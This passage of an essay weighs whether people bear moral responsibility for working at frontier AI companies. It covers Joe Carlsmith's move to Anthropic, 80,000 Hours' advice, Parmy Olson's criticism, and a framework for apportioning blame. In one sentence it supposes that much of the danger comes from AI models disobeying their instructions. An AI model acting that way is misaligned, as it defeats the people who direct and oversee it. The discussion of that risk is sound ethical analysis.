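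The article casts doubt on the replaceability argument. A company that chose you over other applicants probably expects you to do the work better than they would, which is bad if the work is harmful. But it also includes an argument that speeding up AI might sometimes make it safer. If development slows while the supply of computer chips keeps growing, researchers might later make a sudden leap, leaving less time to study models similar to the dangerous ones. An engineer could use this argument to justify almost any work on more powerful models, so she should have some evidence that it applies to hers.

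80,000 Hours writes in *What should you do next?* that people who already work at these companies have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It mentions Jade Leung, once OpenAI's head of governance, who became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Her move shows that an employee can stop helping her company and still use what she learned there. Any judgment of how much good someone does by staying should therefore compare it with what she could do elsewhere, as well as with doing nothing.

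### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith is an unusually clear example of someone who joined a frontier AI company despite grave fears about the technology. After almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, he announced that he was moving to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave.

Carlsmith wrote that the technology had a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might cause this. He thought that no company had an adequate plan, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also did not think that the benefits of advanced AI currently justified the risk. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* describes some company leaders who argue that they do, promising a world without poverty or disease.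 Carlsmith thought the only good defense for trying to build superintelligence was that someone else might build it anyway.

He justified joining Anthropic by arguing that it probably did more good than harm, because a leading company can study dangerous behavior in its own models, set an example and support regulation. He also thought the industry would be worse without Anthropic. But he admitted that this comparison could mislead, because Anthropic's staff would otherwise have been doing something else, and some of them might have done more good outside the company.

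He also thought that his decision didn't depend on this. A new employee normally strengthens whatever his company is already doing, so if the company makes things worse, he does too. But someone whose own work counteracts the company's harm can be an exception, and Carlsmith thought that some safety researchers were. It was less clear that he would be one. He conceded that most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, which better instructions wouldn't do much to prevent.

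Carlsmith tried to limit the ways the job might corrupt him. He negotiated the freedom to write about AI without Anthropic's approval, except about his own work there. He said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job still kept him from doing roughly the public writing he wanted. But he planned to accept equity, at least at first. He gave charitable and personal reasons, and acknowledged that the equity could bias him. Since he thought his employer might help to end humanity, turning the shares down would have been a reasonable precaution. He did disclose the conflict of interest, so others can discount his opinions accordingly.

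In *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, Parmy Olson directed the opposing argument at the company as a whole. She called Anthropic's reasoning circular and asked why an explosive leap in AI would make everyone safer if it came first from the "supposed good guys". Carlsmith does not answer her question in the argument about his own work, but his belief that Anthropic does more good than harm depends on a good answer.

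### What each side disputes

The people in this argument disagree less about the danger than one might expect. The table shows how they would answer the four questions about rank, knowledge, influence and cost.

| Position | Rank | Knowledge | Influence | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never take the job | Junior staff are responsible too | Staff already know enough | Staff speed AI up and can't steer the company | Low, because they can find other work |
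| 80,000 Hours | The type of role matters more | The danger is serious, and staff should keep checking | Often good in safety roles, usually bad elsewhere | High pay traps some people, so they should prepare to leave |
| Carlsmith | Not part of his argument | Accepts the danger | His own work may reduce it | Tries to keep it low |
| Doubters about extinction | Not part of their argument | The danger is exaggerated | Not part of their argument | Not part of their argument |

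Only the doubters mainly dispute knowledge. Olson quotes Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, who doesn't think the predicted explosion in AI abilities is as real as Anthropic believes. Olson also thinks it makes more sense to worry about cyberattacks and threats to privacy than about extinction. If the doubters are right, AI staff bear much less blame, but they would still share responsibility for the break-ins of 2026.

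Carlsmith and the critics mostly disagree about influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure compares how likely a disaster is if a person does her job with how likely it would be if she did something else. If a safety researcher's work makes a disaster even slightly less likely, the difference counts as zero and she has no blame for it. If the strictest critics are right, her work makes a disaster more likely and she has some blame. Whether she has any blame therefore depends on whether her work raises or lowers the risk, which nobody can measure, and not on how many colleagues she has.

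In that situation, it is fairer to judge an employee by how well she has supported her belief than by whether it turns out to be true. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that we need not calculate blame from a person's own probabilities. If a driver who has had several beers sincerely thinks he is safe, we should use the probability he ought to have had. So a safety researcher who believes she is reducing the danger should be able to name something the company did differently because of her. If she has been there for two years and can't think of anything, she has good reason to doubt her belief.

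Hardly anyone in the dispute says much about what an employee would lose by refusing. Most of the advice is for people who could easily work somewhere else, and it is reasonable to assume they would lose little. That assumption is unreasonable for the visa holder, or for the operations worker whose son needs expensive medicine. A critic who tells everyone at an AI company to resign has probably not thought about them, and the charge of a grave wrong applies to them least.
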